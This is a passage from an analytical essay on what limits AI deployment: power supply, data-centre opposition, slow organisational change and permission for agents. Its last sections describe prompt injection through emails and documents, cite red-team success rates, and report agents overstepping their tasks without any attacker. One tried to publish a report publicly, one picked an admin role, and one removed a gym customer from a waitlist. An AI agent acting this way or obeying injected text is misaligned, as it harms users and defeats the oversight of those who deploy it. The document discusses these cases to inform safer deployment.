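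Some rough arithmetic supports this. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Running one kilowatt for a whole year takes 8,760 kilowatt-hours. Even at the average American household price of 16 cents, that costs about $1,400. Suppose the data centre cost $45,000 per kilowatt and loses its value evenly over five years. Then a year of standing idle wastes

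$45,000 ÷ 5 = $9,000 per kilowatt,

while paying double the household price for all five years adds

5 × $1,400 = $7,000 per kilowatt.

A company with chips in hand should therefore pay twice as much for power rather than wait a year for it. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals also have a lot to spend. They planned $715 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with just under $600 billion for the whole US energy sector in 2024.

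Some of that money is already buying power plants. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. Ostrovsky cites a 140-megawatt xAI data centre that came online in 122 days. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Texas with no grid connection, powered by more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Using many small engines is one way to avoid the five-year wait for a large turbine. Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 megawatts of even smaller engines.

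A data centre that relies on its own gas generators needs spares for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, and the IEA calculates that it must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. OpenAI's 500 engines add up to at least 2.1 gigawatts, about 50% more than the campus's computers need, although cooling uses some of the extra power. American developers had proposed 47 gigawatts of such projects by 2026, but only about a fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, and doubts that it is always faster, because turbines are scarce.

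Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and until manufacturers expand, an AI company that pays more mostly moves ahead of another buyer rather than increasing the total supply. Small nuclear reactors won't help until around 2030, when the first are due, although data-centre companies had conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of them by the end of 2025.

A cheaper approach is to use the existing grid better. Operators build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it is idle for most of the year. In Texas, 42% of capacity sat unused for half of 2024. If data centres agreed to cut their electricity use in the busiest hours, many more of them could connect before anyone built new power plants.

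*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) estimated how much new load the American grid could take on. It compared existing demand in the 22 largest grid regions, which serve 95% of the country's load, with the peak that planners had prepared for. According to Utility Dive, these regions could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. Current US peak demand is about ten times the 76-gigawatt figure.

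A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours. Giving up 0.25% of that, or 2,190 megawatt-hours, is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours or running at half power for 44. A cut of 0.5% would make room for nearly 100 gigawatts, with each reduction lasting less than three hours on average, according to Mother Jones (2025). On the earlier assumption that an idle year costs $9,000 per kilowatt, losing 0.25% of the year costs about $22 per kilowatt, while waiting one more month for a connection costs $750.

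The study used totals for whole regions, so it can't show whether a particular substation could take a particular data centre. The grid operator must also be able to rely on data centres to cut their demand. Ostrovsky says that if this were easy, they would already be doing it. Batteries may help. They usually run down after a few hours, so they are a poor substitute for a power station, but that is long enough for many of the reductions Norris and colleagues have in mind. The IEA thinks data centres could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth demand at AI sites, which can swing by more than half a site's rated capacity within a second.

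Construction so far fits the view that power delays data centres more often than it prevents them. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The IEA's satellite tracking found that the capacity of AI-focused sites more than tripled in 18 months. Both could have grown faster with easier access to power. Stargate, a group of data centres led by OpenAI, had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, out of the more than 9 gigawatts that Epoch projects by 2029.

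Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov go further and argue that electricity was nowhere near being the limit. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) summarises their calculation that American AI systems produced about 125 tokens per person per day with the infrastructure of 2024, while the available energy would have allowed about 44,500. These numbers are a poor guide to 2026. That spring, Google alone processed roughly 300,000 tokens a day for every American. Many of its users live outside the United States, and most of the tokens were probably input, which takes less energy, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap. A national energy total also doesn't show whether a given site can get a grid connection.

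The case for power as the limit is strongest over the next year or two, because a company can't do much in that time about a late substation, however much it is willing to pay. Over five years or more, high prices should lead to more turbines, power lines and batteries, unless rules or voters block them.

### How much of the limit is political

Several of the delays come from rules rather than a lack of equipment. The National Center for Energy Analytics argues that the United States could technically build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants it needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) likewise puts more blame on how regulators measure, price and manage the effects of data centres than on the data centres themselves.

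Better rules could shorten the queue for grid connections. Works in Progress proposes that grid operators auction places in a fast track, so that developers with real customers would pay to go first and speculators would drop out. Texas already lets power plants connect before all the upgrades are ready if they switch off when the lines are full, and its queue for new plants moves faster than any other American operator's. But better rules can't speed up transformer production, and they do little for a developer whose neighbours oppose the project.

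Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, publishes the most widely cited count of American projects that local opponents have blocked or delayed. The IEA quotes its figures for the second quarter of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give later figures.

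| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Blocked or delayed projects totalled $156 billion in 2025, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The number of projects has risen much more than their total value, because the average disputed project fell from about $5 billion in the spring of 2025 to about $1.5 billion a year later. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion of halted investment for the third quarter of 2026. "Halted" may not mean the same as "blocked or delayed", so this figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

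The counts show the trend but are a poor measure of lost capacity, because a project delayed by a few months counts the same as one that a town refused for good. Some projects might never have gone ahead anyway, because many developers make speculative plans, and a developer that one county turns away may build in the next. Dividing $130 billion by the IEA's cost of $45,000 per kilowatt gives about 3 gigawatts for the worst quarter. If the announced sums leave out the chips, the true figure is much higher. Even 3 gigawatts in one quarter is substantial compared with the 16 gigawatts that developers planned to open worldwide in 2026, although most of the disputed projects were probably due later.

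Opponents have also organised. Active groups increased from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, according to Fortune (2026), and they now exist in 49 states. More than 70% of Americans oppose building a data centre in their area, Denning reports. State legislators filed over 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and those in 14 states proposed temporary statewide bans on new projects. The proposals came from both parties, and Maine came within one vote in its House of becoming the first state to impose a ban. Developers have begun to sue over refusals. Many state governments still want the projects, and at least 37 offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025.

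Much of the anger is about electricity bills. A utility recovers the cost of new lines and substations from its customers, at prices that regulators approve. If it builds them for a data centre and spreads the cost over everyone, households pay part of it. A resident quoted in Fortune complained that the cost of improvements "doesn't go to the developer." But where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for existing equipment, and everyone else's share falls.

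The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower average prices. Prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres. Some industry observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead, and point out that Texas, which relies less on forecasts to set prices, saw a much smaller rise despite its own data-centre boom.

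In PJM's region, the connection queue helped raise costs. Electricity suppliers there paid $14.7 billion at a 2025 auction to guarantee future generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress estimates that connecting just 30% of the renewable projects that had waited for five years or more would have cut that cost by 63%. So the same backlog can delay a data centre and raise its neighbours' bills, which gives them another reason to oppose it.

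Developers' ways around the grid can also make opposition worse. On-site gas avoids the queue and spares other customers the cost of new lines, but it puts a power station near people's homes. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung diseases, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's data centre after the company installed its turbines. Flexible use seems likely to provoke less opposition, because it needs fewer new power plants. The IEA also recommends special tariffs that make data centres pay for the upgrades they require. A company that would pay double for power can afford these tariffs, so disputes over bills should be easier to settle than objections to noise, water use or AI itself.

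Governments outside the United States sometimes stop data-centre projects for reasons other than a power shortage. China has cancelled many data centres since senior officials, including the president, warned against building too many. Those cancellations suggest that officials fear having too much capacity in the wrong places.

### How to classify a refused site

Suppose a developer has 500 megawatts of chips on order and a signed grid agreement, but the county refuses to rezone the land. There will then be 500 megawatts less computing power than planned because the public refused permission. People can accurately cite this as evidence either that capacity limits AI or that permission and trust do.

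A county's refusal of a data-centre site reduces AI deployment only if customers somewhere want more computing power than they can get. If other data centres have room, the same work can run there. A hospital that won't let AI read its scans is different, because it would still refuse however many data centres the country built. If limits are classified by what AI users are short of, the refused site therefore belongs with the hardware limits, even though the remedy may be a fairer electricity tariff or a different decision by the county.

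## The case that organisations change too slowly

People who think organisations are the main limit believe that most firms can't make good use of the AI they already have, so more chips and electricity would do little for them. A new model can reach millions of users in a day, but a firm then has to reorganise its data, software, jobs and budgets around it, which can take years.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the best-known version of this case in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity is, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They think better models would not shorten the wait much, because most of the causes of delay lie outside the models.

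### Four stages at different speeds

The essay divides progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, list a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
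| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption by early users | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Diffusion, with the adaptation it requires | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

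The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need to see how a product fails in use before they can improve it. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because the practice had to happen safely on real roads.

Offices have a milder form of the same problem. Much of what an organisation's staff know has never been written down. For example, an experienced insurance adjuster may know which repair firms pad their bills. A developer can't download that knowledge, and lessons from one insurer may not apply to the next. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect much of the learning to happen separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation.

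They think the delay is longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Their earlier work listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

### What would change their minds

In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology answered common misreadings of the essay of the same name, including one about speed. It distinguishes diffusion from deployment, which it uses to mean releasing a capability to users, a narrower sense than putting it to work on real tasks. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

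Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, but they wrote that their forecast had never relied on AI progress stalling. They added that a breakthrough the next day should therefore not make anyone more sceptical of the forecast.

They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. Even then, they expect outside obstacles to slow its effects. They are also developing tests to show when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. Once agents passed, what happened next in that field would be a much harder test of their theory, because a lack of capability could no longer explain any delay. If the field then changed within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against them. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong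 about the whole picture and not just a detail.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view in *Import AI 458* (2026). He argues that if AI advances as far as he expects, nobody will be able to treat it as a normal technology. The two sides could agree on everything AI will be able to do next year and still disagree about how quickly a bank or hospital would change in response.

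Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that criminals who want to misuse AI skip the slow stages, because they don't have to get an organisation to adopt it first. The same is true of freelance programmers. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the cause of the delay, AI should spread fastest among people who need nobody else's cooperation.

### Why electric motors took 40 years to pay off

People who argue that organisations change too slowly use the electric motor as their main historical example. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes the steam-powered factory that came before it. A single large steam engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts and gears carried its motion to each machine. Electric motors were driving factory machinery within a few years of the first power stations, yet by 1900 they supplied less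 than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

Electrification came in three steps, according to *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. They then divided the machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor.

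The first two steps saved a little energy but left the factory much as it was. The third let owners redesign it. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990), an economic historian's explanation of why computers had not yet raised productivity, lists the benefits. Without heavy shafts overhead, buildings could be lighter and cheaper. They could also have a single storey, because engineers no longer had to stack floors to keep the shafts short. Managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant and stop one section for repairs without shutting down the rest.

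Engineers understood these advantages by about 1900. But a steam factory that still worked was too valuable to scrap, so the new design appeared first in industries that were growing and needed new buildings anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Many other owners added motors to their old shafts, which left them with more equipment for roughly the same output and lowered their measured productivity. The country also had few architects and engineers who knew how to design an electric factory, and they learned on the job, one site at a time. Electricity became cheaper after about 1914, which gave owners another reason to switch.

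Electric motors supplied half of factory power by about 1920, some 40 years after the first power stations. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was 5 percentage points higher over the next decade than over the previous one. David found that growth rose most in the industries that installed the most motors, and that this relationship accounted for about half of the overall rise. Other changes, such as shift work and continuous production, may explain much of the rest. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the evidence for individual factories is thinner because the original census records no longer exist.

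Steam followed a similar pattern. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small share of the economy. Steam required workers to move into factories, and computers later required firms to reorganise their administration.

### Why the costs come before the gains

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a machine. Staff who spend a year designing a better way to work also create something valuable, but the accounts mostly show their wages and lower output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed that this makes measured productivity too low while firms are building new processes and its growth too high once they start to benefit. On a graph, measured productivity dips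 and then climbs, like a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $200,000 of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI. Assume that what they build is worth as much as the services they would otherwise have produced. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and everyone is 15% more productive.

| Year | Staff serving customers | Staff building the new process | Recorded output | Output including the new process |
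|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $18 million | $20 million |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $18 million | $20 million |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $23 million | $23 million |

Productivity is flat for two years and then rises by 15%, but recorded output per employee falls by 10%, stays there for a year and then rises by 28%. Even the 15% figure overstates the gain, because the firm now relies on a $4 million asset that is missing from its accounts. If wear and financing cost $1 million a year, the real gain is 10%.

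Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher if the hidden investment that went with computers and software were counted. They inferred the size of this investment largely from the stock market, reasoning that investors value a company's processes as well as its equipment. An overvalued market would therefore inflate the result. A dip in measured productivity is also not enough to show that gains will follow, because a company that wastes two years on a failed AI project looks the same in the accounts as one that is about to benefit.

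*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and colleagues, 2025) uses data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, collected with the US Census Bureau. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that they were changing how they made things. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

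The early losses fell mostly on older businesses. About a third of the losses at older plants came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets. The study supports the view that reorganisation causes early losses, and also shows that a firm can reorganise badly. Its data predate ChatGPT, and AI that inspects parts or schedules machines may be harder to install than a chatbot. The later gains also overstate what a typical adopter could expect, because they apply only to firms that survived.

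Productivity figures are a poor guide to deployment for the same reason. A firm at the bottom of the J-curve may be using a lot of AI. But the dip helps explain why managers with annual budgets hesitate, since they have to accept two years of poor results before a good one.

### One process, from pilot to full use

For example, suppose six adjusters at the insurer that receives 10,000 claims a day test an AI system on 500 old claims for water damage. Someone has put all the documents in one folder. The system reads each claim and proposes a payment, the adjusters agree with nearly all of its proposals, and after six weeks everyone considers the pilot a success.

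Nobody has gathered the documents for a live insurance claim into one folder. Policies are in one database, photographs in another, repair invoices in an email inbox and notes of phone calls in a third system, and the same customer may have a different number in each. Someone has to match the records and decide which one is right when they conflict. Bain's *The future of opex in the agent economy* calls this stage of deployment "brutal". Every new data source also needs another approval, and staff may not know who can give it.

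The main claims software may be decades old and designed for people typing into a screen. To connect AI to it, engineers have to specify every field the AI will read or change. Bain adds that network security rules hinder this work and that suppliers' instructions may be two versions out of date. If the old system accepts updates only overnight, a decision the AI makes in ten seconds still won't take effect until morning.

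The adjusters' jobs must change too. Suppose each has a target of 25 claims a day. Once the AI handles the easy claims, an adjuster might close only ten difficult ones and look lazy. Until managers rewrite the targets, staff have a good reason to keep easy claims away from the AI. New recruits also learn on the easy claims, so the insurer needs another way to train them.

A small innovation fund probably paid for the pilot. In Bain's example, full use might cost $2 million that nobody budgeted for. The technology department may have to pay while the claims department gets the savings. The purchasing team is used to fixed annual licences and must now approve a service that charges by the token, with a bill nobody can predict. Someone must also run and inspect the system every day, and the firm may have no team for that. Bain sells advice on problems like these, so it has an incentive to emphasise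 them, but they are specific enough for any large firm to check.

Even after an insurer adopts AI, its customers may barely notice. Suppose a claim takes 20 days: 12 waiting for an inspector, five waiting for documents, two for payment and one for the assessment. If AI cuts the assessment to a few minutes, the claim still takes 19 days. To save much more time, the insurer would have to redesign the process, perhaps by accepting a customer's video instead of an inspector's visit and paying small claims immediately.

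Kapoor and Narayanan report in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they repeatedly see AI speed up a part of the work that was not the bottleneck, because earlier technology had already made the easy improvements. In some fields, competition also cancels the benefit. If lawyers on both sides of a case can draft faster, each may file more. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) warn in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that advanced AI will not by default get clients the results they want for less money, which can be read as a warning about this kind of competition. Lawyers using AI to file more would still count as deployment, possibly a lot of it.

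### OpenAI's measure of the gap

AI companies have begun to make a similar argument. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical user uses them. It says the largest economic gains from earlier technologies came from widespread everyday use, not from invention alone.

OpenAI measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working through a problem before it answers, and which harder questions generally need more of. OpenAI compared subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, so that everyone had access to the same models. A power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Power users also used almost three times as many per message, which suggests that they asked harder questions and sent more than twice as many messages.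 OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times the typical Plus user's total.

Countries differed less than individuals did. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the top ones used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as the bottom ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. But $20 is a lot of money in Pakistan, so people who pay that for ChatGPT there are probably unusually keen, as OpenAI partly acknowledges.

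The sevenfold figure compares some users with others and doesn't directly measure what the models could do. Almost any product has users who rely on it far more than the median customer does. A physicist and a florist could both use ChatGPT as much as their work justifies, and one could still use it seven times as much as the other. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy and thinks it understates the overhang because it leaves out the most advanced users and tools. A better sign of unused capability is that 19% of active users at companies paying for ChatGPT Enterprise had never tried its data analysis tool and 14% had never used its reasoning feature, though some of them may have had no need to.

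The figures also don't show whether users are slow to adopt the products or the products are awkward to use. When GPT-5 began choosing automatically whether to reason at length, the use of reasoning rose dramatically, although users had not changed their habits.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments bring the company's products into schools, health services and public offices. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) presented the sevenfold gap alongside an expansion of that programme and warned that countries that fall behind may find it hard to catch up. OpenAI earns nothing extra when someone who already pays a flat $20 a month uses its products more, but it does earn more from a contract with a ministry. The measurements may well be accurate, but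 it doesn't follow that governments should close the gap by working with OpenAI.

### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Factory owners had to wait for buildings to wear out, which was one of the main reasons for the 40-year delay. Office workers can start using a new model in a browser the afternoon it is released, because the expensive equipment is in someone else's data centre. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that instant access has removed a bottleneck, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to learn how to use it while prices fell and websites multiplied. People now get access to AI immediately, but they still have to learn how to use it.

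AI can also help install itself, which no motor could do. It can read old software, write the code that connects two databases and turn a recording of an adjuster at work into a draft procedure. Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to a job, whereas firms had to rearrange jobs to suit earlier technologies. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $917 in usage fees. If agents can do that, replacing the insurer's old claims software may no longer be a ten-year project. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents' instructions ran to many thousands of lines. An insurer would likewise have to work out exactly what it wanted, including the exceptions that only its staff know about.

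People who expect slow change can therefore accept that AI can do the technical work and still expect delay. An agent may write a database connection in minutes, but the manager responsible for the database has to agree to it. The agent can propose new targets for adjusters, but it can't make a department head accept a smaller budget. Staff who fear for their jobs also have little reason to explain what they know to the system that might replace them. David also noticed that old factories eventually fell apart, whereas a firm's data and routines don't physically wear out, so nothing forces the firm to replace them. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

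Competition may supply the pressure to change that organisations otherwise lack. Newcomers have no old process to rebuild, and Second Thoughts raises the possibility that they will outcompete more cautious firms, as Uber did with taxis. A new insurer could design its claims handling around AI from the start. It would still need a licence, capital and customers, so this would also take years, but probably not 40. The history of the electric motor is good evidence that large gains depend on reorganisation, but much weaker evidence about how long it will take to reorganise an office.

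The number of tokens the world processes is growing tenfold a year, which would be unlikely if organisations were holding back most deployment. But much of that growth may come from programming, where the work is already digital, tests quickly show whether the code runs, and one engineer can often start using an agent without redesigning a department. Slow organisations could then be keeping AI out of most of the economy's work while a minority of fast ones use enough of it to fill the world's data centres.

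## The case that AI agents lack permission to act

A firm that has connected its databases and rewritten its staff's targets still has to decide what an AI agent may do without asking. People who think permission is the main limit believe agents could already finish far more work than anyone lets them. An insurer's agent might assess a claim correctly and then wait because it can't access the payment system or because a manager must approve each step.

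A chatbot needs little authority. It can tell a clerk that a repair bill matches the estimate, and the clerk decides whether to pay. An agent that pays the bill itself has to read the company's email and accounts and instruct its bank. The email, accounting and banking systems must each check who is making the request (authentication) and what that person or program is allowed to do (authorisation).

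### Paying one invoice

Suppose a building firm invoices the insurer $4,200 for drying out a customer's house, and the insurer wants an agent to pay it.

An agent first needs an identity. The quickest solution is to lend it an employee's login, but the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls this practice the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members of the foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, report that insurance companies already have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs attribute these decisions to the adjusters, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent was at fault. The foundation wants each agent to have its own credentials, linked to the person or organisation it works for.

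The agent also needs delegated access. OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people let an app read their calendar, uses an access token, a digital pass that opens part of an account without revealing the password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends passes that name both the user who delegated the job and the agent doing it. For this invoice, the pass might let the agent read repair estimates and submit one payment, then expire within minutes. OpenID members have seen companies store agent passes that stay valid for four months.

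The agent also needs a spending limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can set one through signed records called mandates. The first mandate records the user's general instruction, such as "pay repair invoices of up to $5,000 that match an approved estimate". The second records approval of a specific purchase. If the purchase meets the conditions exactly, the agent can produce the second mandate without asking the user. Google designed this for shopping, but the same approach suits invoices.

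If the estimate was only $3,900, the agent needs a human to approve the difference. It can send a request to a manager's phone and process other invoices while it waits. The log should then show which agent paid, on whose authority, and who allowed the exception. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records that separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

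Finally, someone has to answer for an agent's mistakes. An expert quoted by Enterprise Security Tech recommends that every agent have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access. An insurer would then know whom to contact when a payment goes wrong, but naming an owner doesn't settle who bears the loss.

### What login systems assume about people

Engineers designed most access systems around employees, who join a company, change jobs occasionally and eventually leave. An employee who clicks "pay" gives a clear instruction, and security software can flag changes in that person's usual behaviour. An agent may make thousands of requests an hour and has to interpret instructions that are often vague. It may also hand part of a job to a second agent that the user has never heard of, and revoking the first agent's access may not revoke the second's.

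South finds that existing standards work well when an agent uses tools inside one organisation while its user is present. They work less well when an agent runs unattended for hours, serves several people with different permissions, or deals with other organisations. The insurer can therefore build a reasonably safe agent for its own accounts department without waiting for new standards. It would be much harder for the insurer to let the building firm's agent into its systems to chase a late payment, because the insurer didn't create that agent and may not know who controls it.

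The main American effort so far has put off the harder problem of agents from untrusted outside sources. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, first demonstrate how companies can identify agents, delegate limited access to them and log what they do. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"), lists a summary of those comments, and the project is seeking more. It is meant to produce a practical guide that companies would not have to follow.

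NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with AI agents, such as sharing passwords and granting broad access, although existing standards would prevent many of them. It describes consumer agents as a harder problem, because a shop has little control over an agent that logs in with a customer's password.

The OpenID Foundation says that concerns about identity and accountability are already slowing the adoption of agents in regulated industries. It gives no figures, and because it writes identity standards, it has an interest in finding that identity is the problem. It also reports that companies give their identity teams days rather than months to connect agents, and that the teams cut corners as a result. Cautious firms may be waiting while hurried ones go ahead without proper controls, and only the cautious firms would be evidence that missing permission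 limits deployment.

### What human approval costs

Suppose the insurer's agent proposes 500 payments a day, and an employee takes three minutes to approve each one, compared with the five minutes a clerk would need per payment without an agent. Approving all 500 would take 25 staff hours a day, while checking only the riskiest tenth would take two and a half.

| Method | Payments a person handles | Staff hours a day | Hours saved |
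|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks do everything | 500 | 41.7 | None |
| Agent, with every payment approved | 500 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Agent, with the riskiest tenth approved | 50 | 2.5 | 39.2 |

The fraction of staff time saved is

1 − (share checked × approval time ÷ time to do the job by hand).

With full approval, the agent saves 40% of staff time here. If a clerk could do the job in three minutes, the agent would save nothing, and if the approver needed six minutes to work out what the agent had done, the insurer would be better off without it. Approval time also rises with the number of steps. In an example from South, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. Approving 300 of them at three minutes each would take 15 hours.

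*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in long tasks. It recommends matching the checks to the risk and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable.

Selective checking lets some errors through. Suppose ten of the 500 payments are wrong and six of those are in the riskiest tenth. Even a perfect reviewer who looks only at that tenth will miss the other four. But checking everything may not catch all ten, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50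 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an accountant would, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check. But even a milder effect would matter for the insurer. Approving 500 payments a day would occupy about three full-time reviewers, each checking around 160. If each reviewer caught every error in their first 50 payments and, after a decline in proportion to the testers', about 30% of the rest, together they would catch roughly five of the ten errors. One fresh reviewer checking only the riskiest 50 payments would catch six, in a tenth of the time.

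That result depends on knowing which payments are risky. A forged bill for $900 may look routine, and a fraudster who learns the threshold will stay below it. The insurer could also check nine of the other 450 payments at random, which would take 27 minutes a day. But with four errors left among the 450, these checks would find one only about once every 12 days, so the insurer would be slow to notice that the agent had become less reliable.

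Some errors don't show up in the finished work. An agent might make a payment correctly but send a customer's file to the wrong person in the process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' mistakes and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. Such supervision would probably take longer than three minutes per payment.

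### Why firms withhold access

An agent that reads invoices, emails or web pages is reading text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. The agent may follow them because language models take in their owner's instructions and outside documents in the same form. This is called prompt injection. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an agent monitoring a mailbox to download harmful software. Prompt injection can do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot because an agent can do more than give a bad answer. For example, it can send money if it has access to a bank account.

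How often such attacks work depends on the model and its safeguards. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 test scenarios ten times against each of several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models protected by Anthropic's automated check. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with a comparable safeguard and in 19.03% with full access, although OpenAI has since updated the safeguard. Even no successes in 720 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and real attackers can keep trying.

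Agents also go beyond what they were asked to do when no attacker is involved. Inside Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check blocked both actions. A gym's booking system in Australia had no such check. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report that an AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

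It can be reasonable for a company to limit an agent's access. Suppose an agent saves $3 of staff time per invoice, but with one invoice in 10,000 a fraudster tricks it into paying out as much as its limit allows. If the limit is $50,000, the expected loss is $5 per invoice, which is more than the agent saves. Lowering the limit to $5,000 cuts the expected loss to 50 cents and makes the agent worth using. Narrower permissions can therefore increase deployment. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners similarly advised organisations to introduce agents step by step, strictly limit their access and keep them to low-risk tasks.

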